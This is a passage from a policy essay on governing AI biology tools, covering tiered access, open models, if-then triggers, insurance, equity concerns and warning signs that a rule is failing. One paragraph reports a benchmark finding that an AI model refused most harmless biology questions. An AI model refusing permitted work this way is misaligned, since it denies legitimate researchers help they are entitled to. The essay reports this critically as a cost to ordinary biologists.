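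AI companies already run similar schemes. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence. Checks like these confirm who users are, but not what they will do later. An insider with a good job and a real project could pass every check, so at the higher levels the provider also has to review its logs.

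### Open models

Under Carter and Butchello's framework, developers should release a model fully and openly only at level 1. General protein and genome models can fall in level 2, so the small ESM3 and Evo 2 might both have required registration. Registration is a light burden for users, and download sites such as Hugging Face can already require it. But Carter and Butchello acknowledge that groups with few resources or high staff turnover might struggle to maintain even this. A law could leave the level 2 controls voluntary and make controls binding at levels 3 and 4, which should contain far fewer tools.

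Evo 2 also shows why it is hard to regulate a model after its release. When it came out in February 2025, it resembled the framework's example for level 2. Researchers later used Evo models to write the bacteriophage genomes that worked in the laboratory, and validating new designs in this way may justify a higher level. An assessor could now move Evo 2 up, but people who have already downloaded it would keep their copies.

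For models already in circulation, the authority can still require an assessment of new versions and of agents that use the models. It can also ask download sites to stop offering a level 4 model. Removing the model would stop some casual users but not someone who already has a copy or can find one elsewhere, so the assessment has to come before the first release.

### If-then commitments

A rule also needs a way to respond to new evidence. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes how a trigger agreed in advance can help. In 2023, H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Panjabi's team had already chosen sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. The team compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unusual, and did not alert the president. The trigger would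 have required a rapid response if the virus had been spreading between people.

The US National Academies proposed a version of this for AI and biology in 2025. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces the recommendation, which would have the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute track both datasets and capabilities. For example, if scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, evaluators would check whether AI models can predict or design that trait. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, they would assess the risk of weapons development.

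These commitments avoid restricting research based on speculation. Data can give early warning because a model usually needs the data before it gains the ability. However, in the Academies' examples the "then" is always to watch or assess more closely, so someone still has to decide what happens if the assessment goes badly. A two-stage rule can fill that gap by attaching a risk level, and therefore a duty, to each result.

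Panjabi proposes three triggers closer to physical harm. The first is evidence that a person without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required expert judgement. The second is an AI-generated sequence of concern reaching a DNA supplier or automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He pairs these triggers with independent testing before deployment, watermarking and tracing, and wider DNA screening. But some of these measures have to be in place before the trigger, because a supplier may be unable to tell that AI generated a sequence unless the design tool already watermarks its output.

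The filter's numbers should change by the same method. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to amend its compute thresholds without new legislation, while California's law requires only an annual review. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, develop a definition that is based on relevant capabilities and can change over time. For the two-stage rule, legislators could set the aims and procedures in the statute and put the data levels, functions and compute figure in an annex. The authority would revise the annex each year, tightening or loosening it, and publish its reasons.

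The authority will not learn about the tools its filter misses unless it looks for them. If it used the middle filter and examined 50 unflagged tools at random, it would have only about an 8% chance of finding a dangerous one. It would do better to examine tools that came close to being flagged, such as models just below the compute threshold or trained on BDL-2 data.

### Liability and insurance

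Mandatory insurance would make developers pay for risk before any harm occurs. In the version the Belfer Center describes, developers of higher-risk systems would have to carry liability insurance or show they could pay for harm. Insurers would charge less for models with better testing and safeguards. For catastrophes, Congress could follow US nuclear law and protect compliant companies from liability above a limit that the industry funds.

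A risk-based premium is attractive because it would put a price on the capability externality. In the earlier example of the downloadable toxicity predictor, valuing each of the 1.5 expected deaths at $10 million gives a fair premium of $15 million a year. A university group that gives its model away could not pay that, so compulsory insurance would in effect ban the release. That might be the right outcome for such a dangerous tool, but only if the estimate were sound. Nobody has the data to make a sound estimate. A cap on liability would make the premium affordable but weaken the incentive to be careful.

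Courts would also have trouble deciding who was responsible. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out that one company may supply the model, another the biological material, and a third may run the experiment. A released pathogen can spread to several countries, each with its own courts and insurance rules. Some insurers, including Munich Re, already sell cover for AI risks, but the risk of an epidemic is much harder to price than the risk of a chatbot's errors.

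Liability is more useful as a supplement. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest offering tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits to organisations that use independent audits, thorough testing and sequence screening. Academic groups might gain more from free computing, and Carter and Butchello recommend that funders host models at little or no cost to developers who manage access properly.

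### Burden on small laboratories and poorer countries

Most developers, including those of 937 of the 1,000 tools in the illustration, would only have to answer the three filter questions. But the remaining few could face high costs. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about hosting fees, legal fees for licences, and the staff time needed to verify users. Without public funding for these, a developer might abandon a useful tool because compliance cost more than the scientific work.

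Checks on users can also be unfair. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They report suggestions that a person should review applications rather than leave the decision to automated checks, and that legitimate users should have free or low-cost access. A provider could also accept membership of a relevant scientific group in place of a university address.

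Managed access can help some of the same people. Running a downloaded model takes hardware and technical skill, so a free online service may be more useful to a small laboratory than open weights. That depends partly on who hosts it. Scientists abroad might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government, and some researchers fear that identifying themselves could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

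### Loss of open science

Scientists share code, data and weights so that others can check and extend their work, and many journals and funders require it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* adds a practical objection from an academic who sits on promotion committees. Those committees took years to start giving credit for open-source software, and most would not yet count a managed release as comparable. For this reason, and because of the cost of running a service for years, the author doubts that managed access will be widely adopted in the laboratories that build most new models.

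Restricted release can still allow peer review, because a provider can give reviewers the full model. Carter and Butchello describe a precedent in which Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation arranged tiered access to sensitive data and tools from a study in Science. But under restricted release only a few approved reviewers can look for mistakes, which is a good reason to keep level 4 small.

### Benefits forgone

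Lu and Lewis object that calling biological AI "dual-use" encourages governments to concentrate on limiting harm and neglect the benefits. They want public investment in areas companies neglect, such as new antibiotics and treatments for extremely rare diseases, and in shared projects on the scale of the Human Genome Project. They don't oppose safety rules, and suggest governments could require testing once good central benchmarks exist. The two-stage rule is compatible with this, but the authority should have to count the projects delayed or abandoned because of the rule as well as the dangerous tools it catches.

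BioTIER, a benchmark of 542 biology questions for language models, measures both kinds of error by recording how often a model refuses hazardous questions and how often it answers harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless questions before the figure rose to about 57% in early November. A regulator that looked only at dangerous requests would have missed how this hindered ordinary biologists. BioTIER also has a middle group of questions classed as suitable for verified researchers, which corresponds roughly to levels 3 and 4 of managed access.

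### Tools moving to lenient jurisdictions

Developers work in dozens of countries, and a model posted in one is available in all of them. A strict national rule could therefore send releases abroad without making anyone safer.

The authority can reduce this problem by applying the rule to anyone who offers a tool in its market, as the EU's AI Act does. Funders and journals can require the same assessment for grants and publication, which matter more to an academic group than access to any one market. The Belfer Center proposes eventually extending safeguards through a treaty with mutual audits. None of these measures would stop a developer who wants to publish a tool anonymously.

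If an equally capable tool is already freely available abroad, restricting the domestic one adds little protection, and the assessor should take that into account. But if every country reasoned this way, the most lenient one would set the standard for all. Comparing new tools with a fixed baseline would slow this loosening of standards.

### Signs that the rule is failing

An authority could check for these signs each year:

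- Every flagged tool is a chatbot. The filter is probably detecting size or publicity instead of biological capability.
- Developers declare narrow purposes to the authority while their papers and advertisements describe much wider uses.
- Training runs cluster just below the compute threshold, or large models appear as several smaller ones.
- Assessors clear nearly every flagged tool, which suggests that the filter is too broad, or restrict nearly every one, which suggests that it is too narrow or that they are not really assessing.
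- The authority finds more dangerous tools by calling them in than through the filter.
- Many tools reach the market because the assessor missed its deadline.
- High-risk tools usually reach the assessor after their weights are public.
- Providers turn away applicants from small or poor institutions much more often than others with similar projects.
- No tool's level has changed since its release, although the agents that can operate it have improved.
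- Investigators of an accident or attempted attack find a tool that nobody had flagged.
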